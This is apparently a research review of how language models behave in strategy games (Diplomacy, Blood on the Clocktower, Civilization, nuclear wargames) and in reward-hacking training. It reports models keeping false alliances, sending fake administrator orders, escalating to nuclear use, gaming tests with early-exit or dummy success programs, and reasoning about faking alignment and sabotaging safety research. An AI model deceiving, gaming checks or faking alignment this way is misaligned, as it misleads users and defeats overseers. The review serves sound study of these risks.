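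The evidence for this idea is weak, though the idea is attractive because it would mean that promises affect what language models do even when nothing enforces them. A clear difference in one condition and an unclear one in the other don't establish that messages changed anything. The gap between the two models grew by about 2.5 points, but the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that change, assuming ordinary two-sided tests, so chance could easily account for it.

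Even if the change is real, restraint by o3 is only one possible cause. Messages may have helped Kimi-K2 instead, as they did when it used them to frighten Italy into retreating. A more direct test of restraint would be to count how often o3 passed up an undefended centre belonging to a power it rated as an ally, and how often it took one from a power it rated as neutral.

Imran found a weak parallel in Coup, a card game of bluffing and elimination. Games in which the models could talk lasted slightly longer than silent ones, which Imran took as a sign of reduced aggression. But talk can also make a game longer by helping the weaker players team up against the leader, without making anyone less aggressive.

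### Different models on the same board

Duffy first ran these games for Every, a technology newsletter and software company. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, launched in June 2025, models played the seven powers and could each send up to five messages in a negotiation phase. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes dozens of games in which o3 kept up false alliances for many turns before attacking. In one, o3 organised a coalition to stop Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself. Anthropic's Claude models kept preferring peace "even when it meant certain defeat".

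o3 seems to have deceived Germany on purpose, rather than just changing its plans. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to exploit Germany's collapse. The promise counts don't include this kind of evidence. o3 also persuaded a Claude model to leave its ally by offering a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

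These are highlights that Every chose from long games, so they don't show how often each model lied. The larger comparison by Duffy and colleagues gives some support to this picture of Claude. As most models gained centres, they rated more of their rivals as enemies, while the rivals' view of them stayed more neutral. The exception was Claude Opus 4, which, according to Every, "actually softened with strength."

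For the other models, seeing more enemies might just reflect the rules, since nobody can win outright without taking centres from other players.

Claude's refusal to attack is harder to explain by the rules. The Claude models had the same rules and goal as o3, and Every reported that they stayed cooperative in games where this meant losing. Cooperation that hurts a model's chances of winning is as informative about the source of its behavior as an attack that does. Unless the Claude models misjudged the position, the cause must be how Anthropic trained them.

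Post-training is the most likely reason that different companies' models play differently. The models probably learn from much of the same human text, including many stories of ambition and betrayal, but each company has its own way of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. A model trained to be honest and considerate towards users might behave somewhat the same way in a war game. But the companies also choose different data, model sizes and methods for teaching models to reason, so comparing their finished models can't isolate the effect of post-training. A better experiment would start from one pretrained model, give copies of it different post-training, and have them play the same positions.

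Closely related models can also play differently. Claude Sonnet 4 comes from the same company and generation as Claude Opus 4, but it was the best player with plain instructions in Every's test of models playing France. A reputation for peace in Diplomacy doesn't carry over to every game either. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In their work on the Diner's Dilemma, every player in groups of Claude Opus 4.6 went back on its first announcement.

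Shi and colleagues also noticed that some models took an announcement as a binding signal for coordination, while others took it as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, this mismatch produced a payoff gap of up to five points, which did not narrow if the model in the minority spoke last. Post-training may therefore affect which statements a model treats as promises, as well as how readily it breaks them. A model that takes all talk in a game to be part of the game may treat saying one thing and doing another as legitimate, like bluffing in poker.

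Opponents can change a model's behaviour too. Kimi-K2 bullied Devstral-Small in the game with Italy, but in another game it played Turkey against o3's Russia and surrendered Constantinople for a ceasefire. Russia took the city and then attacked Ankara. Kimi-K2 thanked o3 and gave it intelligence about Italy as Russia destroyed Turkey's last unit. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. Two games aren't enough to establish this, particularly since Kimi-K2 was a large power in one and under siege in the other, and many players would be polite in a weak position. Giving it the same position against both opponents would test the claim.

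### When the rules assign the lie

A model that never lies in Diplomacy may be unwilling to lie or bad at it. Researchers can measure its skill at lying separately by telling it to deceive, so that its willingness matters less.

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion in a Diplomacy position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, then counted how many stopped calling it an enemy. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. The most effective method was a message disguised as an order from the game's administrator, to which the recipient was supposed to answer "Yes, my liege." Duffy and colleagues report success rates of 31% for these fake orders and 11% for lies. Without the fake order, GPT-4.1-mini could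 hardly persuade anyone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did better. Because the models were told which method to use, the experiment doesn't show how often they would have chosen to lie.

The rules of hidden-role games give some players a reason to lie. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) tested language models on one such game, Blood on the Clocktower. A small evil team know each other, and one of them, the Demon, kills a player each night. The good players don't know who is evil, and have to find and execute the Demon by daily votes. Each player also has a special power, and some of the information these powers provide is false.

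Patel ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap that predicts it would win about 92% of games between them. A model's rating covers its games on both teams, so some of Astra's lead may come from catching liars.

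In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who gets clues about which players are evil. An evil teammate whose power worked even after death privately offered to be accused. The Demon accused him, the village executed him, and another player's power confirmed that he had been evil. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, took this as proof that the Demon really was the Investigator and trusted it until the evil team won.

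This was deception even by a strict definition, because the evil players discussed the plan in private before carrying it out, and it gave the other players a false belief that helped the evil team win. But it reveals little about Astra's inclinations, because the game assigned Astra to the evil team, and an evil player who tells the truth will lose. The killing is also part of the role. A model that enjoys deceiving people and one that deceives only when a game requires it would score equally high in these games.

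The benchmark is more informative about Claude models' reputation for being peaceful. In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the Demon's teammates would secretly become the new Demon if it died. That teammate joined the call to execute the Demon, but asked the village to execute a player who claimed to be the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint is a good character whose execution makes evil win. The Saint agreed. Claude models in late 2026 could deceive, whatever had kept earlier ones honest in Diplomacy.

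*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a simpler game, Among Us. Crew members try to finish their tasks while hidden impostors kill them. The impostors win once they equal the crew in number, and lose if the crew ejects them all or finishes the tasks. The researchers recorded each agent's statements and moves so they could compare the two. Impostors can be expected to give false alibis, but a lie by a crew member would reveal more about the model, because the crew can win by working and telling the truth.

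In So Long Sucker, a four-player game designed by John Nash and three other game theorists, players form temporary alliances, but only one can win. *Deception Scales*, a project page about language models playing the game, presents the results as evidence that deception becomes more effective as games grow more complex. According to its chart, a Gemini model won 9% of the short games and 90% of the long ones, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 67% to 10%.

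An inconsistency on the page weakens this reading. The chart is labelled as showing games with talking, but the table lists the 9% and 67% under silent games.

| Share of games won | GPT-OSS | Gemini | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games, silent | 67.4% | 9.3% | 18.6% | 4.7% |
| Short games, talking | 32.6% | 34.9% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Long games, silent | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Long games, talking | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

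If the table is right, Gemini was already level with GPT-OSS in short games where players could talk. It also won most of the long silent games, where it couldn't lie in words. Much of its success in long games therefore came from its moves. The percentages are consistent with only ten long games in each condition, so the difference between seven wins and nine could easily be luck.

The project also tried to separate lies from careless talk by giving the models a private channel for thinking and counting how often what they wrote there contradicted their public statements. It found 41 contradictions for Gemini and nine for GPT-OSS. But according to the same page, GPT-OSS never used the private channel, so its nine must come from something else or be a mistake. The method is sound for models that use the channel.

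Better tests of a model's inclination to deceive let the model choose whether to do so. In one of the simulations mentioned earlier, agents with hidden roles decide for themselves whether to defect. If honest play also had a fair chance of winning, the share of games in which a model chose to deceive would measure its inclination, and how often its deception succeeded would measure its skill. Researchers could then gradually raise the reward for deception and see when each model started deceiving.

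### What the models already know about the games

People have written about all these games, and a language model's training data very probably includes descriptions of Diplomacy as notorious for backstabbing and of impostors in Among Us inventing alibis. The model may lie in such a game because players lie in those accounts, without working out that a lie would help. Its lying would then reflect the game's reputation more than any tendency of the model's own.

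Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy is too open-ended for a model to master by memorising its training data. That is a good reason to trust the scores, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a model can imitate a treacherous diplomat without remembering particular positions.

Some of the models' behaviour looks like acting. In one game, DeepSeek-R1 opened with the unprompted threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Every noticed that R1's personality changed with the country it was playing. All countries play by the same rules, so the differences may come from what people have written about the Ottomans or the British. They may also come from the map, since Turkey starts in a corner and Germany in the middle. Swapping the names of two countries but not their positions would show which explanation is right. If R1's style followed the name, the cause would be human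 text rather than the map.

Other results don't fit the idea that the models simply repeat their training text. A model repeating expert advice on Diplomacy would be unlikely to leave more than half its units standing still. The small models seem to have learned what kind of game Diplomacy is but not how to play it, as one would expect if they were trained on more stories about the game than instructions for it. If nearly all the models have learned the game's reputation, that alone can't explain why o3 made false alliances while Claude models stayed peaceful. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) measures how much language models' negotiating tactics differ from those of human players. Close similarity would be evidence of imitation, though people and models could also arrive at the same tactic because it works.

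Models can rely less on memorized play when a game is new. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models in one-on-one matches in which players see only part of the map and receive little more than the rules. They can send each other messages, but nothing they write is binding. The models bluffed without being asked to deceive. In 28% of the messages that losing players sent near the end of a match, they made threats they could not carry out. They mentioned only 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of their tank production and 22% of their attacks.

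The models may have been concealing their silos when they didn't mention them, but the researchers could not rule out forgetfulness or the timing of construction as the reason. The empty threats are easier to interpret, because a threat that the sender cannot carry out is false when it is made. The experiment rules out copying from accounts of this particular game. The models could still have drawn on accounts of conflict in general, because a game with tanks, silos and threats resembles much writing about war, in which losing generals often bluff.

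To go further, researchers would have to remove the war theme as well as the familiar name. They could do this in Diplomacy without changing any legal move or payoff. Provinces could become lettered points joined by lines, armies could become tokens, and supply centres could become points that each earn a player another token. If a model broke fewer non-aggression pacts in this version than in the original, the difference would be the part of its pact-breaking that it had learned from stories about war.

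## Civilization and nuclear-crisis games

Civilization, unlike Diplomacy, offers peaceful routes to victory. A language model that attacks its neighbours in Diplomacy may only be doing what the rules require, but one that conquers them in Civilization when it could have won by science or diplomacy has made a choice. That choice could come from the goal in its prompt or from its training text.

### Winning without conquest

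*CivRealm* (2024) connects AI agents to Freeciv, an open-source game in the style of the early Civilization games. It counts a language model's knowledge of history, warfare and politics as an advantage, because human players have similar knowledge. But this knowledge makes the model's behaviour harder to explain. A model that raises an army may have worked out that the map favours war, or it may be imitating the empires described in its training text.

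*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of civilisations in Civilization V. The model sets the overall strategy, and other software carries it out. Over 2,327 complete games, the models were competitive and, according to the paper, had distinct play styles. Having other software do the fighting is useful for studying conquest because a model's record then depends more on what it was trying to do. When a model moves every unit itself, a peaceful record may only mean that it is bad at fighting, as with the small models that stood still in Diplomacy.

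*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on which kinds of victory models achieve. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5 played Civilization VI against the game's built-in opponents. In 19 of the 23 games, a player could win by science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy or score. The models won three of those games, all by science. They lost the other four games, which allowed only a military victory.

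No model therefore won by conquest, even when no other kind of victory counted. But these results cover only wins, so a model that spent two hundred turns at war and lost would look the same as one that never built an army. Andrews and colleagues released complete logs of the games, so a researcher could look for attempts at conquest by counting declarations of war and captured cities.

The models expanded, but all of them had received a playbook that recommended two cities by turn 40 and four or five by turn 100, and warned that an empire with too few would struggle to catch up. By turn 100, Claude and GPT averaged 4.67 cities, Gemini 4.00 and Kimi 3.00. We have no comparable games without the playbook, so we can't tell how far the models would have expanded on their own. The playbook also recommended settlers, which found new cities on unclaimed land, so much of this growth may have taken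 nothing from rivals.

The models often ignored other parts of the playbook, such as its advice to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning. They checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 20 of their defeats, a check would have revealed the danger at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of those the model never checked during that time. A player who notices a threat late may have few peaceful responses left.

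This seems to have happened in a game described in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by one of CivBench's developers. The agent had built a large trade network, had allies on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. French culture had been spreading through the world's cities for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed, and none of its peaceful countermeasures worked. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won by a different route.

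One game can't show how often agents do this. The order of events suggests that the aim of winning led to the attack, since the agent had relied on trade and alliances until these could no longer stop France. The agent may still have got the idea from its training text. Andrews and colleagues note that models have had a decade of guides and forum posts about Civilization VI to learn from, but very little about Freeciv.

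### The escalation ladder

A Civilization game can stay peaceful for hundreds of turns, whereas a crisis simulation begins with a confrontation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. Language models ran several invented nations and chose actions from a menu that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. An escalation score weighted each action by its severity, so a nuclear strike counted far more than a threat. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

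The models in that study are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. In each game, two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games in total.

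On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal declaring what it intends to do and an action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time. The menu has 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option has a number that the models don't see. Complete surrender is −95, returning all forces to their starting positions is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. The first option that uses a nuclear weapon against an enemy is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850, and an all-out nuclear attack is 1,000.

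Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The wins in the table don't include games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Games in which it reached 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
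| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

Claude escalated steadily and often threatened cities, but never launched an all-out attack. Gemini was erratic and the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did once. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won most of them.

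In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450, the level Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The number of games with a deliberate nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. Two of the options above 450 are only threats, and three times a model made such a threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. The simulation also included accidents, which randomly raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. Both times GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, it had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it. King's College London's publicity for the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats, but according to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game.

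A rate per game also sounds more extreme than the same behaviour counted per decision. Payne found 28 actions at 450 or above that had another turn after them. Even if both sides had also reached that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 658 actions, or 11%. If each decision has an independent chance p of reaching 450, the chance that a game with n decisions includes at least one is

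1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides, so a 9% chance of nuclear use per decision is enough to produce it in 95% of games. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions about nuclear crises, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Payne's result, because a 2% chance per decision would still lead to nuclear use in 47% of games this long.

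### Signals against deeds

Payne found that the models often didn't do what they had signalled. Their actions matched their signals 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they were below 200 on the ladder, but exceeded its signals 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above 500. Payne concluded that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

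Part of this pattern comes from the way Payne measured it. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal, and the steps at the bottom of the ladder are much closer together than those at the top. Announcing formal protests (3) and then sending troops across the border (50) therefore counts as a match, while announcing a nuclear demonstration (250) and then making a nuclear threat (350), only one step higher, does not. The figures also appear to group turns by the action taken, which makes high actions look more deceptive, because a model that acts at 850 can do less than it announced only if it announced 950 or 1,000.

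It is also unclear whom the signals could deceive. According to Payne's appendix, a rival sees a signal only on the following turn, next to the action the model took, so a false signal can't mislead the rival about the current turn, though it can affect the model's reputation. Claude's private reasoning is better evidence of an intent to exploit a false belief. In one passage Payne quotes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude notes that its rival probably expects more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". But the rival had formed that expectation from Claude's earlier restraint, which may have been sincere.

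### What the rules and deadlines rewarded

In Payne's simulation, the player that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more it gains. A player that gets five points ahead wins immediately. A restrained player therefore loses ground unless its opponent is equally restrained.

The prompts also encourage escalation. In one scenario, the model reads that backing down will cause its allies to defect. In another, it reads intelligence reports that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, along with the line, "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." In a third, it reads that defeat means the destruction of its political system and that it must consider all options.

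These conditions help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, a result Payne calls remarkable and puzzling. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 7% of choices. A concession in this game loses territory and, according to the prompts, invites disaster, and nothing in the rules rewards a settlement that leaves both sides better off. Backing down would also have lost opponents territory, so it is unsurprising that they did so after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

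A deadline makes escalation even more attractive. A model that is behind on the last turn will lose if it does nothing, and its rival has no later turn to retaliate. In a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In Welfare Diplomacy too, players can gain by cheating when the victims have too little time left to respond.

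However, Payne didn't compare otherwise identical games with and without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had the most alarming stories, including the expected nuclear attack and the threatened regime, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stories. Earlier rounds of the expected-attack scenario, in which the simulation didn't enforce the deadline, come closer to isolating its effect. GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in those rounds, even though the prompt stated that survival required striking first. Payne doesn't report how many of those games were played.

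The models all played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain why they differed. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint while it lost territory, and it often accurately described its losing position. Even when it turned to nuclear weapons, it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. People may prefer cautious answers, and the model may carry that caution into a war game. But the models also differ in many other ways, so Payne can't show that this training was responsible.

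### The strategists' library or the assigned goal

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to the text they learn from. They describe the available writing on nuclear strategy as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies", because its classic authors were interested in threats, commitment and resolve. Few people have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials tend to keep their doubts private. A model trained on this record would have learned from far more arguments for standing firm than for giving way.

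Payne had anticipated a version of this objection. He argues that if the models were just copying the Cold War, they would have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the real governments did. But Panda and Reddie's argument is about what strategists wrote, and strategists such as Kahn, whose book is the source of Payne's menu, wrote at length about climbing the escalation ladder. So models could behave differently from Cold War governments and still be following the strategists' writing.

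The text explanation does not easily account for GPT-5.2, which was presumably trained on the same classics as its rivals but escalated much less when it had no deadline. Its later training may have suppressed what it learned from them. Payne argues that training on human feedback restrained GPT-5.2 until the pressure became too great, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis Panda and Reddie credit to him, that such training produces escalation.

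League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that escalation comes from the model's goal. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, face a crisis over a long-disputed border. In the first version, the models set their own aims and held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

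The goal is the most likely reason for the change, because extra weapons alone had not led to war. But League and Dawson played only a few games of each version, so chance could have produced some of the difference. Their games also differed from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. A menu full of nuclear options might lead a model to moves it wouldn't otherwise consider. Escalation doesn't require a menu, since nuclear weapons appeared in the third version without one, but a menu may still make escalation more likely.

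Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their multiple-choice questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about nuclear crises and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. Most of these 40 answers combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as backing diplomacy with pressure. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two reviewers thought the answer was closest to what the same model had usually chosen from the original list. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. So in single questions, a menu seems to push models slightly towards force, but not enough to explain a change from no nuclear use to nearly universal use.

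The order to settle the dispute "on its terms" doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Red's model had to get from that goal to a nuclear strike, either by calculating that a strike would work or by recalling that states in its position make threats and carry them out. So the goal may explain why Red stopped looking for a compromise, and the training text may explain what it did instead.

Text also seems to have overridden the position on the board in League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game world. A player calculating from the position should sometimes have decided not to invade. The model's knowledge of what Napoleon did explains the invasion better.

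Jensen and colleagues found a more general effect by changing the name of the country that the model was advising. They wrote 76 nuclear-crisis scenarios without real countries, then inserted the names of nine nuclear-armed states in turn, keeping the rest of the text identical. When advising North Korea, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight escalated most when advising North Korea, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 escalated most when advising France or Pakistan.

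These questions had no score to maximise, and the situation stayed the same, so the models must have been using what they had learned about each country. Some of the differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in the follow-up with the extra option, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A good human adviser would consider such policies too. The experiment shows that text affects escalation, but it doesn't show that the models escalate more than the facts justify.

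Pressure in the prompt mattered less. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change. But these sentences didn't order the models to win, and the models faced no opponent who could exploit their restraint. Their answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

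Comparing models with people in the same game would help show how much of the escalation comes from the game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national-security experts. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded differently when the scenario changed. That game had no nuclear options, so we can't tell from it whether people would have climbed Payne's ladder.

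For a direct comparison, researchers could give human players Payne's prompts, rules and deadlines. If the human players reached 450 about as often as the models did, the design of the game would be the simplest explanation. Experts in nuclear strategy have read Kahn too, so the human players should include people who haven't. If the experts escalated more than the others under the same rules, that would be some evidence for Panda and Reddie's view of the literature.

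### Separating goals from text

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The model would choose from a menu in half the games and describe its moves freely in the other half. Within each half, it would set its own goal in some games and be given one in others. They estimate that this would take a few hundred games, which is about right for a large effect. Detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40% with the usual standards of evidence takes about 80 games in each of the four conditions.

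The experiment would separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu, but it needs a third kind of goal, such as reaching a settlement that both sides will accept. A model given the goal "Settle the dispute on your terms" has something to achieve but is also told not to compromise. If nuclear use rose with that goal but not with the mutual settlement goal, the cause would be the demand to prevail rather than simply having a goal.

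The scoring rule should vary too. In one version, the more escalatory side would gain territory, as in Payne's simulation. In another, both sides would lose more from a nuclear strike than the territory is worth. A model that escalates in order to win should behave differently in the two versions.

None of these changes tests whether power-seeking comes from training text, because they all leave the model's training data the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied that data in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while more text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

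This is direct evidence that the text a model is trained on can affect its behaviour, even after developers have trained it further to be an assistant. But Tice and colleagues varied text about AI, while Panda and Reddie's argument concerns text about states and war. Descriptions of AI systems might influence a model's behaviour more than books about nuclear deterrence do, because they describe systems like the model itself. Tice and colleagues also used models that were small by current standards.

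Researchers could test Panda and Reddie's claim by training three copies of one model on equal amounts of extra text. The first would get strategic writing about threats and resolve, the second would get strategic writing about negotiated settlements and ending wars, and the third would get text on an unrelated subject. All three would then receive the same post-training and play League and Dawson's border crisis, both with their own goals and with the order to settle it on Red's terms.

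| If escalation comes from | Games with self-set goals | Games with the order to settle on Red's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | All copies mostly find a compromise | All copies escalate about equally |
| The text | The copy that read about threats escalates most | The same copy escalates most, by about the same margin |
| Both together | All copies mostly find a compromise | The copy that read about threats escalates much more than the others |

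The last row fits the existing evidence best. League and Dawson's models compromised until they had a reason not to, and the results with different countries suggest that a model's training data affects how far it escalates.

Even a clear difference between the copies would have two possible explanations. A model trained on a lot of text about nuclear threats may escalate out of habit, or it may have learned to use threats well enough that escalating works. Researchers could check this by including positions in which a nuclear threat makes Red less likely to get its terms. A copy that had learned strategy would hold back in those positions, while one that had learned a habit would make the threat anyway.

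## Does behaviour in games carry over to open-ended work?

Outside games, people ask language models to write software, sell products or deal with suppliers. Games could matter to this work in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence. A model that lies in a game may also lie to customers or to its employer. Training on competition may change how a model behaves at other tasks. Or the work itself may share the features that made expansion and betrayal advantageous in the game, in which case an agent could behave the same way without carrying over any habit.

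### Lying in a game and lying at work

Shi and colleagues found in their repeated games that a model's honesty in one game poorly predicts its honesty in another. Ordinary work differs from Diplomacy more than other games do, so we can't use the number of lies a model tells in Diplomacy to estimate how many it would tell customers.

A direct test would give a model the same decision under two descriptions. Suppose a supplier asks whether another firm has offered a lower price. No other firm has, but saying yes would win a discount. In one version, the model reads that it is playing a card game and that the discount is worth five points. In the other, it reads that it is answering email for a small shop. If the lies disappear in the second version, the model treats games as a special case. Running the test on several models would also show whether those that lie most in the card game lie most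 for the shop, which a company choosing between them needs to know.

Such a test would need many trials, because a clean record in a short one is not very reassuring. A model that lies in 5.8% of its tasks has about one chance in twenty of getting through 50 tasks without a lie. At that rate, an agent that answers 10,000 emails a day would send 580 false ones.

### When training rewards cheating

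Diplomacy's rules allow bluffing, but training can also, usually by accident, reward conduct that breaks the rules. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding agent, for instance, can write a program that exits early with the signal that normally means success, before the tests have checked its answers.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that had flaws of this kind. The models already knew about the flaws from the prompt or from documents written for the purpose. After learning to cheat, they also behaved badly on unrelated tests, and some sabotaged research on AI safety. In half of its responses, even to questions as simple as "What are your goals?", one model reasoned about pretending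 to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment."

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented cheating in training from leading to other misconduct by giving the model permission to cheat. They added a line to the training prompt that began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help them understand the tasks. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder line, which said the task was just to make the grading script pass, worked equally well. They compared the effect to the party game Mafia, in which a friend's lies reveal little about the friend's ethics because lying is part of the game.

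The reward taught the model to cheat but not to sabotage research. Their explanation is that the model had already learned from human text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission to cheat broke the association. If they are right, training a model to lie in Diplomacy, where everyone accepts lying, should do less harm than training that happens to reward fooling a grader. Researchers could check this by running the same misalignment tests on the Qwen3 model that Yan and colleagues studied, before and after its Diplomacy training.

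*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, stayed flat in runs where they never did, and stayed nearly flat when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable. The researchers then tried to teach models the same idea through documents. The models came to say that cheating was compatible with good conduct, and maintained this in debate, but this did not prevent wider misalignment. Permission to cheat therefore seems to limit misalignment when it comes with the task, but a general belief that cheating is acceptable is not enough.

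Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four openly available models and programming problems that had three known flaws. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct varied widely. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, on the six tests that Anthropic had used, for their four runs in which models learned about the flaws only from documents and then began to cheat.

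| Run | Average of all six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague. A model that has become generally malicious should do badly on other tests too. The two runs of Olmo 7B differed only in their random seed, yet one framed the colleague far more often than the other. In two of the four models, documents about cheating raised misalignment before reward training began, so the reward was not the only cause.

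The experiment did not confirm the effect of permission either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B under six different instructions, and misconduct was most common after training with instructions that permitted cheating. But the rates were low and uncertain, and someone replying under their post accepted that the results don't support much of a conclusion.

In July 2026, another team removed the documents and hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b using only reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks, and let the models discover flaws themselves. Both models came to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one task it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. However, misconduct on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, apart from a fault that Kimi had shown before training. The team also told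 the models that cheating was terrible while continuing to reward it, hoping they would learn to defy instructions in general. Cheating dipped briefly and then recovered, and almost nothing else changed.

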